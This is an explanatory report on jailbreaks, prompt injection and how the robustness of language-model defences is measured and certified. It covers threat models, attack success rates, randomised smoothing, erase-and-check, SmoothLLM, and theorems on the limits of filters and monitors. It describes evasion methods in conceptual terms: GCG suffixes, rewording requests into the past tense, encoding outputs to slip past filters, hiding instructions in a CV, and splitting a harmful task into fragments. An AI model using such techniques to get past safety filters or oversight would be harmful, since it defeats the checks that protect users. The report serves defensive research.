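# Measuring the Robustness of Language Model Defences: Certificates, Empirical Tests and Reporting

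## What language model defences do and what robust means

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chat assistants, coding tools and agents that read email all generate text this way. Developers want these systems to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon, and to follow instructions from their users but not from strangers. A defence is anything developers add to the system or train into it to stop misuse or manipulation.

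Users usually misuse a model through a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to comply with a request it should refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a security term for a survey). The attacker starts with a harmful base request *P*, which the model would normally refuse, then rewrites or wraps it using a transformation *T* and submits *T(P)*. A judge, who may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether the response fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge should compare the response with *P* rather than *T(P)*, because the transformation may have made the original request unrecognisable.

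In a prompt injection the user is the victim. Someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model acts on them. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The weakness comes from the token loop, in which the model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on this point: "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC's own guidance, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, treats the problem as a residual risk that no product can fully remove. The risk is greater when the model can call other software, because an attacker who controls the model can then use that software too.

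### The main families of defence

Surveys sort defences by where they act. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses six stages, from the training data to a guard on the finished answer. A coarser grouping is enough for measuring robustness.

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and continue training until the model refuses such requests on its own. This adds almost no computation to each later query. But *GUARD-SLM* (2026) notes that such training may fail on jailbreaks unlike those in the training data, and that it can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

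Developers can also add safety instructions to the prompt without retraining the model. Most systems have a system prompt, a text that the developer places before every conversation, and a safety reminder can go there. However, the model receives the reminder as more tokens, which have no special priority beyond what training has given them.

Filters run outside the model. An input filter may measure perplexity, roughly how improbable a string of tokens is, and block the scrambled-looking text that some automated attacks produce. An output filter screens the model's answer before the user sees it. Llama Guard, a separate classifier that checks conversations for harmful content, can be used as an output filter. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) lists it among the standard defences.

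Some defences monitor a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, for patterns typical of an attack. *GUARD-SLM* presents a defence of this kind for small language models.

Randomised preprocessing makes random changes to the input. SmoothLLM, for example, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. Each query therefore requires several model runs. An attack that depends on an exact string of characters tends to fail. Randomised smoothing builds a proof on the same idea. Classifications of these defences differ. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) puts perturbation among the prompt-level defences, while Xu and colleagues put SmoothLLM among the output filters, presumably because it combines responses.

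Real systems often stack several of these, so a robustness figure belongs to a whole configuration and not to a model's name.

### The threat model

No system resists an attacker with unlimited powers, such as one who can rewrite the model's parameters to get any output they like. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources they can use. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences of image classifiers, treat the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, they argue, the claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute. Their threat model covers goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, is similar. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs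 Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add computational effort to the threat model.

In a jailbreak, the attacker wants the model to give a harmful answer to a base request, while in a prompt injection the attacker wants it to act against the user's wishes, such as by forwarding a private file.

Attackers are classified by knowledge mainly as white-box or black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and architecture and can compute directly which changes to the input would help the attack. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but can still adapt each prompt to the last refusal and practise on a similar model. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, use "grey-box" for partial knowledge. Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which they call Kerckhoffs'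 principle. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and querying the system does not reveal it. Fresh random draws meet both conditions, so the designer of a randomised defence may keep the draws secret but must still assume that the attacker knows the method.

Permitted changes are easy to state for images, where no pixel's value may change by more than a fixed amount, usually written ε. For text, one can cap the number of replaced tokens, but a real jailbreaker may rewrite the entire prompt. Threat models also exclude some attackers. Xu and colleagues, for example, exclude those who can fine-tune the model or write the opening words of its reply. Either ability may be a real danger to a particular product, but an attack that uses it does not refute a robustness claim whose threat model excludes it.

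The attack budget may be measured in attempts, computation, money or hours. A defence that withstands ten attempts per request may fail against ten thousand.

### Attack success rate and the two-sided bound

The simplest summary of a test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of base requests on which an attack succeeds under a stated rule for counting attempts. With *N* base requests, and *Sᵢ* equal to 1 if the judge counts a success on request *i* and 0 if not,

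ASR = (*S₁* + *S₂* + … + *S_N*) / *N*.

Xu and colleagues use the same formula but define *N* as the number of attempts, so the figure can differ when a tester tries a request more than once. The figure also depends on the choice of requests and judge.

ASR covers only the attacks that someone ran, while worst-case robustness covers every attack the threat model allows. A base request is robust if no permitted input gets the model to fulfil it, and the system's worst-case robustness is the share of base requests that are robust. Nobody can try every permitted input, so the evidence has to bound this share from above and below.

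A successful attack proves that a request is not robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way in, while the defender has to show that there is none. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robustness. A certificate, which is a proof that no permitted input can succeed, shows that a request is robust and so raises the lower bound.

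If attacks succeed on 50 of 100 base requests and a proof covers 5 others, true robustness lies between 5% and 50%. The remaining 45 requests are undecided because they have survived the attacks so far but the proof technique does not cover them. A new attack that breaks 20 of them would lower the upper bound to 30%, and a better proof that covers 7 more would raise the lower bound to 12%. Another thousand failed attacks would change neither bound. A failed proof is also inconclusive. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness for neural networks, observe that when a method cannot certify an input, either the input is not robust or the method is too loose to show that it is.

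The two bounds bracket a defence's robustness only if they refer to the same requests, the same judge and the same threat model. Suppose the certificate assumes the attacker can replace only three tokens, while the tester's attacks rewrite the whole prompt. The certificate then gives a lower bound on robustness to small edits, and the tests give an upper bound on robustness to free rewriting. Robustness to free rewriting can be no higher than robustness to small edits, so the lower bound could exceed the upper bound without contradiction.

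Papers also differ on whether attacks give the upper or the lower bound. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe proving a lower bound or demonstrating an upper bound by attack, as in the example. Schwinn and colleagues instead bound the damage, which they define as the worst change in a model's output that a permitted input can cause, so attacks give the lower bound and certificates the upper. (They call this quantity the model's robustness, although a larger value means a less robust model.) In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) certify an upper bound on error. They show that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can push a certain digit-recognising network above 35% error on its test set, which means its robustness is at least 65%. Measured as damage, the result for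 the 100 requests above lies between 50% and 95%. The rest of this report bounds robustness, so attacks give the upper bound and proofs the lower.

### What happened with image classifiers

Much of this vocabulary comes from a decade of work on image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel an image. In one set of altered images, the network labelled every one an ostrich. They named such inputs adversarial examples, and researchers soon began proposing defences.

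Defensive distillation was among the more promising defences. It trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities instead of the labels. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that on one test network an attacker had to alter 14.08% of the input features on average, up from 1.55%. The defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Less than a year later, Carlini and Wagner published three new attacks that succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. Ignoring differences in how much each attack distorted the images, the upper bound on robustness fell from 99.5% to zero even though the defence had not changed.

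Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, which attackers use to work out how to change each pixel. Harmful inputs still existed, but attackers could no longer find them with the usual search. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples. One of these kept 47% accuracy under attack, so the tests did not refute its authors' claims.

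Some researchers turned to certificates, hoping to escape the arms race. In an early example, Raghunathan and colleagues certified a digit-recognising network, but their method applied only to networks with a single hidden layer. Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where they were available, but judged in 2019 that the best defences without proofs often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude higher than those with proofs.

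The other response was stricter testing, especially with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the share of new defences tested this way had risen from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all. They examined thirteen of these defences and broke them all using only well-known tools. The defences' developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to change it for their own, which made their adaptive tests too weak. Schwinn and colleagues fear that language model research will repeat the cycle under worse conditions, because success is harder to define and the attacker's changes have no natural limit.

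### Worst case, average risk and cost

People who call a system robust may mean that its average risk is low. Average risk is the chance of failure on an input drawn from some distribution, such as a day's ordinary traffic. Sampling estimates it well, but it can be very low even when the worst case is terrible. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, yet an attacker who searches for the bad input may find it quickly. Szegedy and colleagues found that 51% of handwritten digits were still labelled correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable, but none were after deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as large.

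The remaining quantity is the effort an attacker needs to succeed. A defence can raise it without improving worst-case robustness. The technique that Athalye and colleagues used against some of the spoiled gradients often needed more search steps than an ordinary attack, but it still succeeded. Suppose a defence forces attackers from ten attempts per request to ten thousand, after which they always succeed. If the threat model allows ten thousand attempts, worst-case robustness is zero with or without the defence, and ordinary users may see no difference either, but attackers need a thousand times as many attempts. How much that is worth depends on who is attacking, since a casual attacker may give up but an automated script probably won't.

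The term "empirical certification" has no settled meaning in the literature and can cause confusion between proofs and tests. Chen and Liu make the usual distinction between empirical robustness, which is performance against a set of known attacks, and certified robustness, which is provable under stated attack conditions. Here, empirical certification means a robustness claim based on a test whose attacks, budget, sample size and confidence level are all stated, rather than on a proof over all inputs. An example is the claim, at 95% confidence, that a named attack with 100 attempts per request succeeds on fewer than 5% of requests of a given kind. This claim gives a lower bound of 95% on robustness to that attack at that budget. It gives no lower bound on worst-case robustness, because an attack outside the test might succeed on every request.

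## Why proofs of robustness are hard to obtain for language models

A certificate for an image classifier usually proves one kind of statement. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call a classifier *F* locally robust at an input *x* if

*F*(*x′*) = *F*(*x*) for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖*x′* − *x*‖ is the size of the change and ε, as before, is its limit. Such a proof needs a set of inputs that mathematics can cover, a sensible measure of change, a clear test of whether the output is still right, and a network small enough to analyse. Language models cause trouble on all four counts. More computing power would ease some of it, but some comes from the lack of a definition, and several groups have proved theorems suggesting that part of it is permanent.

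### Too many inputs, with nothing in between

A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*ᴸ different prompts of length *L*, so a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens. Possible images are just as numerous, but pixel values vary smoothly, so a proof can follow a whole range of values through the network at once. Tokens have no intermediate values, and although the network converts each token to a list of numbers, replacing one token with another can change those numbers a lot. A proof that treats all the replacements as one continuous range therefore has to cover a large region, most of which corresponds to no text.

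A limit on prompt length makes the set of possible prompts finite, so in principle a tester could try them all. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) did this on a very small scale, planting secrets in models by fine-tuning and recording the response to each of 4,096 prompts. In 30 cases at least one prompt leaked the secret, and a random selection of 256 prompts would on average have missed every leak in about 41% of those cases. Even with every prompt tested, the verdict for one of 48 combinations of secret and model changed when the software processed prompts in batches instead of one at a time.

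No foreseeable hardware could test every prompt of ordinary length, so a usable proof has to cover a vast number of prompts with a single argument.

Discrete inputs also weaken attacks, which loosens the upper bound on robustness. White-box attacks on image classifiers generally broke undefended models completely. But Schwinn and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that automated attacks on language models often succeeded on far fewer than 100% of requests, even against undefended models, and that human jailbreakers still did better. A model's true robustness may therefore be well below the upper bound that attacks provide, and proofs provide only a weak lower bound.

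### No agreed measure of change or of harm

A small change in pixel values rarely alters what a person sees, so ε can stand in for "still the same picture", though only roughly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the example of a stop sign with stickers on it. Anyone can see the stickers and still read the sign, but a classifier may get it wrong.

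Text has no simple measure of distance that reliably tracks meaning. "You may share this file" and "You may not share this file" differ by one word and mean opposite things, while a good paraphrase of either may share hardly a word with it. A certificate covering up to three changed tokens would therefore include the opposite sentence but not the paraphrase. Real jailbreaks use this kind of rewording. Schwinn and colleagues cite work in which putting harmful requests into the past tense, or making them polite, was enough to get past most leading models of the time. People found these weaknesses, which automated attacks had missed.

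One could train a model to score how close two texts are in meaning and use its score as the distance. The proof would then hold only for distance as that model scores it, and an attacker might fool that model too. Mangal and colleagues believe that nobody can formalise semantic similarity, so they treat robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement.

The output causes a similar problem. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a language model picks its reply token by token and gives some probability to a vast number of possible replies. A certificate has to bound the total probability of all the harmful replies, so someone has to define which replies are harmful. Feng and Stiller make the problem precise for leaks of protected text. They define *q*(*p*) as the probability that prompt *p* produces an output that a judge *J* counts as a leak. A certificate at threshold τ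 proves that *q*(*p*) ≤ τ for every prompt in the stated set. *J* must be a computer program that runs in reasonable time. If it fails to detect a disguised leak, the certificate remains valid even though protected text has leaked.

There is no agreed *J* for harm in general. Schwinn and colleagues point out that human raters disagree about what is harmful, and that many replies fall between a refusal and real help, such as a willing but incorrect answer. Some benchmarks also count copyright violations as security failures, though some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing existing text. No theorem rules out a formal definition of harm, but engineering can't resolve people's disagreement about what that definition should be.

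### The cost of exact verification

Once the inputs, the distance and the judge are fixed, a complete verifier is a program that always ends with either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. Mangal and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with showing that complete verification is NP-complete, even for networks of simple units that keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case.

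Feng and Stiller prove similar results for language models with limits on prompt and output length. Deciding whether any prompt causes a leak is NP-complete, though anyone given such a prompt can confirm the leak by running the model. Certifying that no prompt causes a leak is therefore co-NP-complete. Unless NP and co-NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt, some safe models have no short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly. Exact certification is harder still when the model samples tokens at random, because even for a single prompt it can require counting how many of the possible random draws end in a leak.

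These are worst-case results, so a particular model might still be easy to verify, and how easy depends heavily on its architecture. Attention is the operation that lets a language model's computation at one token use information from other tokens. Feng and Stiller give an efficient exact method for models in which every step but the last uses only short stretches of neighbouring text, and the last is a single attention head that covers the whole input. Certification becomes co-NP-complete with two layers of such global attention, even if each layer has only one head. Commercial models have dozens of layers with many heads in each, far more than the efficient method can handle.

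Methods that scale to larger networks give up completeness. A common one passes a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1 and the network computes *x* − *x*. The answer is always 0, but a method that handles the two terms separately can conclude only that it lies between −2 and 2. These overestimates build up from layer to layer, and in a language model each generated token feeds into another pass through the whole network. Eventually the computed range includes both a refusal and a harmful answer, and the proof fails even if the model is safe.

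Developers can train networks to keep these ranges narrow. According to Mangal and colleagues, certified training had progressed by 2023 from toy problems to ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, though complete verifiers still worked poorly on modern networks. Schwinn and colleagues are less encouraging, noting that most certification methods either did not scale to large datasets or required much more computation, and that the smallest language models in robustness benchmarks have more than 7 billion parameters. The looseness of the ranges is an engineering problem on which there has been real progress, whereas NP-hardness is a theoretical limit that applies only to methods that must settle every case.

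### Can training remove a behaviour completely?

Some researchers argue that no amount of progress in verification would help, because the models really are unsafe. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output distribution as a mixture,

*P* = α*P₋* + (1 − α)*P₊*,

where *P₋* is an ill-behaved part with a small weight α and *P₊* is a well-behaved part. Each sentence of a prompt shifts the weights towards whichever part was more likely to produce it. If the prompt consists of text typical of *P₋*, each sentence favours that part by at least an average amount β, on a logarithmic scale. Their main theorem is that a prompt of about

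(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/δ) + log 4)

sentences brings the whole model's expected behaviour to within δ of the worst part's level. (They write ε for δ.) Training that makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only log 1000, or about 7, to the bracket.

For models from the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With values of 18 and 5, the ill-behaved part starts with a weight of about one in 66 million, and each sentence multiplies its odds by about 148. Its weight is around 5% after three sentences and 88% after four. A safety prompt placed before the conversation raises the required length in proportion to the prompt's length. Picking the best of *n* replies adds only log *n* to the bracketed term.

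How much this proves depends on the assumptions about the mixture. Any distribution can be divided into a better and a worse part. The stronger assumption is that the worse part stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the better part as the text grows longer. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to behave badly as a substitute for *P₋*, and mainly tested agreeableness. Their prompts made the chat model disagreeable at roughly the predicted length, about three sentences, but that is quite different from making it give competent help with a weapon.

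The theorem also assumes a model with fixed parameters and no outside filter. It does not apply if training removes the behaviour entirely (α = 0), and a short enough limit on prompt length may prevent an attacker from using a prompt of the required length. Where its assumptions hold, the formula gives an upper limit on the prompt length that a certificate for the unfiltered model could cover.

### Can a filter do better?

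A developer could try to prove something about a filter around the model rather than the model itself. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. Their first argument concerns outputs that are programs. A program might run an unrelated calculation and do harm only if that calculation ends. To classify the program correctly, a filter would have to work out whether the calculation ever ends, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, whose memory, inputs and outputs are limited.

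Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* that, if a model can produce every finite string, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. When no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks every forbidden string also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Capping output length removes this obstacle, because an algorithm can always decide membership of a finite set. However, no general procedure produces the right filter from the cap.

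A filter can make infinitely many mistakes but still make them rarely. If a finite set of strings accounts for 99.9% of what the model produces, a filter that passes only the permitted strings in that set never passes a forbidden output, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Amer and colleagues show that such a filter exists for every policy and every error rate above zero. They do not give a general way to build it, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm could build it in every case.

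Undecidability is a limited obstacle to certificates, because it rules out a procedure that works for every system, while a certificate concerns only one. As Amer and colleagues note, engineers have formally verified an operating-system kernel even though no algorithm can verify every program. They also show that a monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. It may be impossible to tell from an email assistant's code whether it will forward a private file, but a monitor can block the forwarding. Monitoring is a promising defence against prompt injection, but it does little against jailbreaks in which the text the user receives is itself harmful.

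Glukhov and colleagues give a second argument that does cover bounded outputs. Suppose the user can tell the model to encode its answer by any reversible rule, and the filter does not know the rule. Any harmless-looking output might then encode a harmful one. If the filter must block whatever the recipient could decode into something harmful, it must block everything or nothing. The argument assumes the model can apply any such rule without error, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that models may need tools such as a code interpreter to do this. It also treats an output as suspect if it could encode something harmful, however unlikely that is. The rule in the proof turns forbidden texts into permitted ones, so designing it requires knowledge of what the filter permits, which attackers often lack.

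Even where a perfect filter exists, it may need too much computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their main result on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a known, large amount of computation to open. They construct a model that opens such a puzzle and follows the request inside. If secure time-lock puzzles exist, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell prompts that hide harmful requests this way from innocent ones. For output filters, they prove a version that holds even if the filter does more computation than the model. In that proof, they choose the definition of harm so that one model's harmful outputs look the same as another's safe ones.

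The prompt result depends on the filter being weaker than the model, which is realistic because developers want filters to use little compute. The models are less realistic, and Ball and colleagues call the models' behaviour contrived. They reply that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real losses before, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts that took more than $60 million. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely such a model is. The result does mean that nobody can certify such a filter for every model it might be placed in front of, so a certificate has to use some knowledge of the particular model.

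### Harm spread over several requests

A filter that judges one request at a time can also miss a harmful task split into harmless-looking fragments. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor with a fixed window of recent prompts cannot, in general, stop every such attack and still be helpful. A monitor with a longer memory can do both under certain conditions, but it needs information about which combinations of fragments are dangerous.

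They also study how much a monitor must learn to certify safety. In their model there are *n* known fragments, and one unknown combination of *k* of them is harmful. The monitor learns from *q* labelled conversations, each containing at most *s* fragments. Let *K* be the number of possible combinations of size *k*, and κ the number that fit into one conversation. If the monitor must flag the harmful combination with probability at least 1 − η, whichever it is, then the share of combinations that it flags needlessly is on average at least

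1 − η − (2*q*κ + 1)/*K*.

With 50 fragments, a harmful combination of 5, and conversations of at most 10 fragments, *K* is 2,118,760 and κ is 252. After 1,000 conversations, a monitor with a 95% guarantee must needlessly flag at least 71% of the combinations on average. After 4,000, the bound is below zero and no longer implies any false alarms. A monitor that never flags anything would be wrong about only one combination in 2.1 million, the one an attacker would use.

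La Malfa and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and do not claim that safety is impossible. The trade-off depends on the limit on fragments per conversation. If the learner could examine conversations with 49 of the 50 fragments, leaving out a different one each time, 50 such conversations would identify the harmful combination exactly. Their experiments, which involve training but no certificates, suggest that the increase in refusals of harmless prompts varies a lot in practice. On one test set, training a Qwen model as a defender cut attack success from 17% to 7.7% and raised these refusals by only 0.3 percentage points. On another, a Gemma defender cut attack success from 42.1% to 36.2% but raised these refusals from 0.1% to 10.6%.

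The monitor also needs a way to identify which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when attackers and ordinary users both use fresh accounts that the service cannot link, stronger protection necessarily causes more false blocks.

### Whether certification is worth the effort

Schwinn and colleagues explain much of the difficulty by comparing research on language models with research on images. For language models, success is defined more vaguely and there is no set limit on changes to the input. Image researchers also shared datasets and test suites and could inspect most of their models, whereas language model researchers often test closed products that the provider can alter without notice. Certificates already lagged well behind attacks on image classifiers, and Schwinn and colleagues expect larger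 models and the complexity of language to widen that gap. They conclude that this makes reliable empirical testing more important.

Schwinn and colleagues propose studying smaller problems with exact answers. For instance, a tester could check whether a model can be made to use a slur, which is far easier to detect than harm in general. Or a developer could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a hidden trigger, so that the tester knows in advance that a successful input exists. Such tasks would also suit proofs, since a program can check whether the output contains the key. Feng and Stiller's planted secrets are similar. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that progress on simplified tasks could create a false sense of security. They also note that filters for language models can use the meaning of requests and replies and have produced strong results in tests, whereas early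 attempts to detect altered images largely failed.

Mangal and colleagues argue for certification, mainly with image classifiers in mind. A valid certificate covers attacks not yet invented, so no later attack could break it the way Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation. They also argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification need not conflict if inputs with different labels lie far enough apart. A system can also run the certification check on each input as it arrives and decline to answer when the check fails.

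Much of the work on certified robustness is hard to apply to free-form jailbreaks. Texts with different labels can be close together, since a single "not" can separate a permitted request from a forbidden one. Checking each prompt's robustness on arrival helps little if the attacker has already rewritten the whole request, because the check may confirm only that the filter makes the same mistake on all the neighbouring prompts. A certificate ends the cycle of attack and repair only within its threat model, and a jailbreaker can usually find an attack that the threat model does not cover. The case for certification is stronger where the system restricts the attacker, for example when outsiders can fill only a short field in a fixed template and the forbidden outcome is a specific action that a program can recognise.

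## What existing certificates prove

Existing certificates for language model defences hold only against heavily restricted attackers. Most assume that the attacker can replace or add only a few tokens, and most cover a detector's classification of the prompt rather than the model's reply. Because the network is so large, the certification methods run it on many altered copies of a prompt instead of analysing it directly. They rely on two similar prompts often producing the same altered copy.

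### Randomised smoothing, worked through

Take a detector *f* that reads a prompt and outputs 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. Randomised smoothing builds a steadier detector from it in four steps:

1. Copy the prompt, replacing each token with a blank (a "mask") with probability *b*.
2. Run *f* on the copy.
3. Repeat with fresh random masks and average the outputs. The value on which this average settles is the smoothed score *g*(*x*).
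4. Flag the prompt if the smoothed score is at least a threshold τ.

Now suppose an attacker replaces *d* tokens of a harmful prompt *x* to get *x′*. Mask the same positions in both prompts. With probability *b*ᵈ the masks hide all *d* replaced tokens, so the two copies are identical and *f* gives them the same output. In every other case the output can at worst fall from 1 to 0. Those cases have a total probability of 1 − *b*ᵈ, so

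*g*(*x′*) ≥ *g*(*x*) − (1 − *b*ᵈ).

The certified radius is the largest *d* for which the right-hand side is at least τ. The argument does not depend on how *f* works, so it also applies to a closed commercial model that the tester can only query.

Suppose the masking probability is 0.9, the smoothed score is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5:

| Replaced tokens | Chance that masks hide them all | Guaranteed score |
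|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.679 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.606 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.540 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.481 |

The guaranteed score first drops below 0.5 at six tokens, so the certified radius is 5. This radius requires hiding nine in ten tokens in each copy, so the detector would receive about three tokens of a 30-token request.

A score of 0.95 is hardly realistic under those conditions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that a harmful request usually has a few critical tokens and is harmless without them. If there are *K* of them, the masks hide them all with probability *b*ᴷ, and a detector that judges correctly will not flag those copies. Its score is therefore at most 1 − *b*ᴷ. With *b* = 0.9 and three critical tokens, this maximum is 0.27. A score of 0.95 would need at least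 29 critical tokens. When Chen and colleagues masked 90% of tokens in real harmful requests, the average certified radius was 0.12, which means at least 44 of their 50 requests had a radius of zero.

Less masking raises the score but makes the guarantee weaken faster as more tokens are replaced. At *b* = 0.1, replacing one token can lower the score by 0.9, and replacing two can lower it by 0.99.

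Testers cannot average over every possible mask, so they sample some masked copies of the prompt and replace *g*(*x*) with a lower confidence limit on its value. The resulting certificate holds for each prompt with, for example, 99% confidence.

### Erase-and-check

Two defences from 2023 applied the idea of altered copies to jailbreaks. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks that add tokens to a harmful request. One such attack, GCG, automatically searches for a string, often gibberish, to append to the request.

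The erase-and-check procedure needs no randomness. It deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit *d*, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the procedure labels the prompt harmful. When an attacker has appended at most *d* tokens, one of the versions checked is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the procedure also labels the attacked prompt harmful, whatever tokens were added.

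A tester can find the certified detection rate just by running the filter on unattacked requests. Kumar and colleagues, using Llama 2 as the filter, detected 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. A small classifier trained for the task detected all 120 requests held back for testing. These rates hold for every appended string of up to *d* tokens.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Covering an appended string of up to 20 tokens requires 21 checks. If the attacker can insert one block anywhere, the number grows roughly as the prompt's length times *d*. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, the procedure must try every possible set of deletions, which means 4,526 checks for a 30-token prompt and three scattered tokens. The small classifier averaged 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens, compared with about 0.01 seconds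 for a single check.

More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. With Llama 2 and up to 20 appended tokens, the procedure labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly, but accuracy fell faster when the attacker could insert a block of tokens anywhere in the prompt. The safe prompts came from ChatGPT, and real users' prompts may be harder to label correctly. For example, erasing the last few words of "How do I pick the lock on my own front door?" removes the part that justifies the request.

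The guarantee does not cover replaced tokens. If the attacker changes one word of the base request, deleting tokens cannot restore the original, and the defence depends on the filter recognising the new wording.

### SmoothLLM and its revised guarantee

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, give an exact rule for the majority vote in their defence, which changes random characters in each copy of a prompt. Let *R*₁ to *R*_N be the model's replies to *N* such copies. A judge JB outputs 1 if a reply is a successful jailbreak and 0 if not. The vote is

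*V* = 1 if (JB(*R*₁) + … + JB(*R*_N)) / *N* > γ, and *V* = 0 otherwise,

where γ is normally one half. SmoothLLM then returns one of the replies that agree with the vote.

If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability α, the whole defence succeeds with probability

Σ (*N* choose *t*) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*.

With ten copies, the success probability is 99.4% when α is 0.8, 83% when α is 0.6, and 37% when α is 0.4. Adding copies makes the more common outcome more likely to win the vote, so it eventually lowers the success probability when α is below one half.

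Showing that α is high is difficult. Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string is "*k*-unstable", meaning that it works if fewer than *k* of its characters change and fails otherwise. They can then calculate α from how often random changes alter at least *k* characters of the string. But *k*-instability is a property of the attack, not of the model, and an attacker need not use a *k*-unstable string. The guarantee covers all *k*-unstable strings but no others, so it gives no lower bound on robustness to appended text in general.

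GCG, the attack that inspired SmoothLLM, succeeded on 98% of requests against the undefended Vicuna model and on 51% against Llama 2. With more than six copies of each prompt, SmoothLLM cut both figures to below 1%. It also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3% when it changed 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption and found that it fails. As they changed more characters, attack success declined gradually instead of dropping to zero at some *k*. They therefore assume only that, once at least *k* characters of the string have changed, the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. To choose *k*, they fit a curve to measured success rates. For GCG against Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, the fit was

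success rate ≈ 0.292 × exp(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

The curve falls below 5% at *k* = 6. In the example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character attack string, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. At least six of the changes fall within the attack string about 98% of the time. Multiplying this probability by 0.95 gives an α of at least 0.93, and a vote of ten copies then succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

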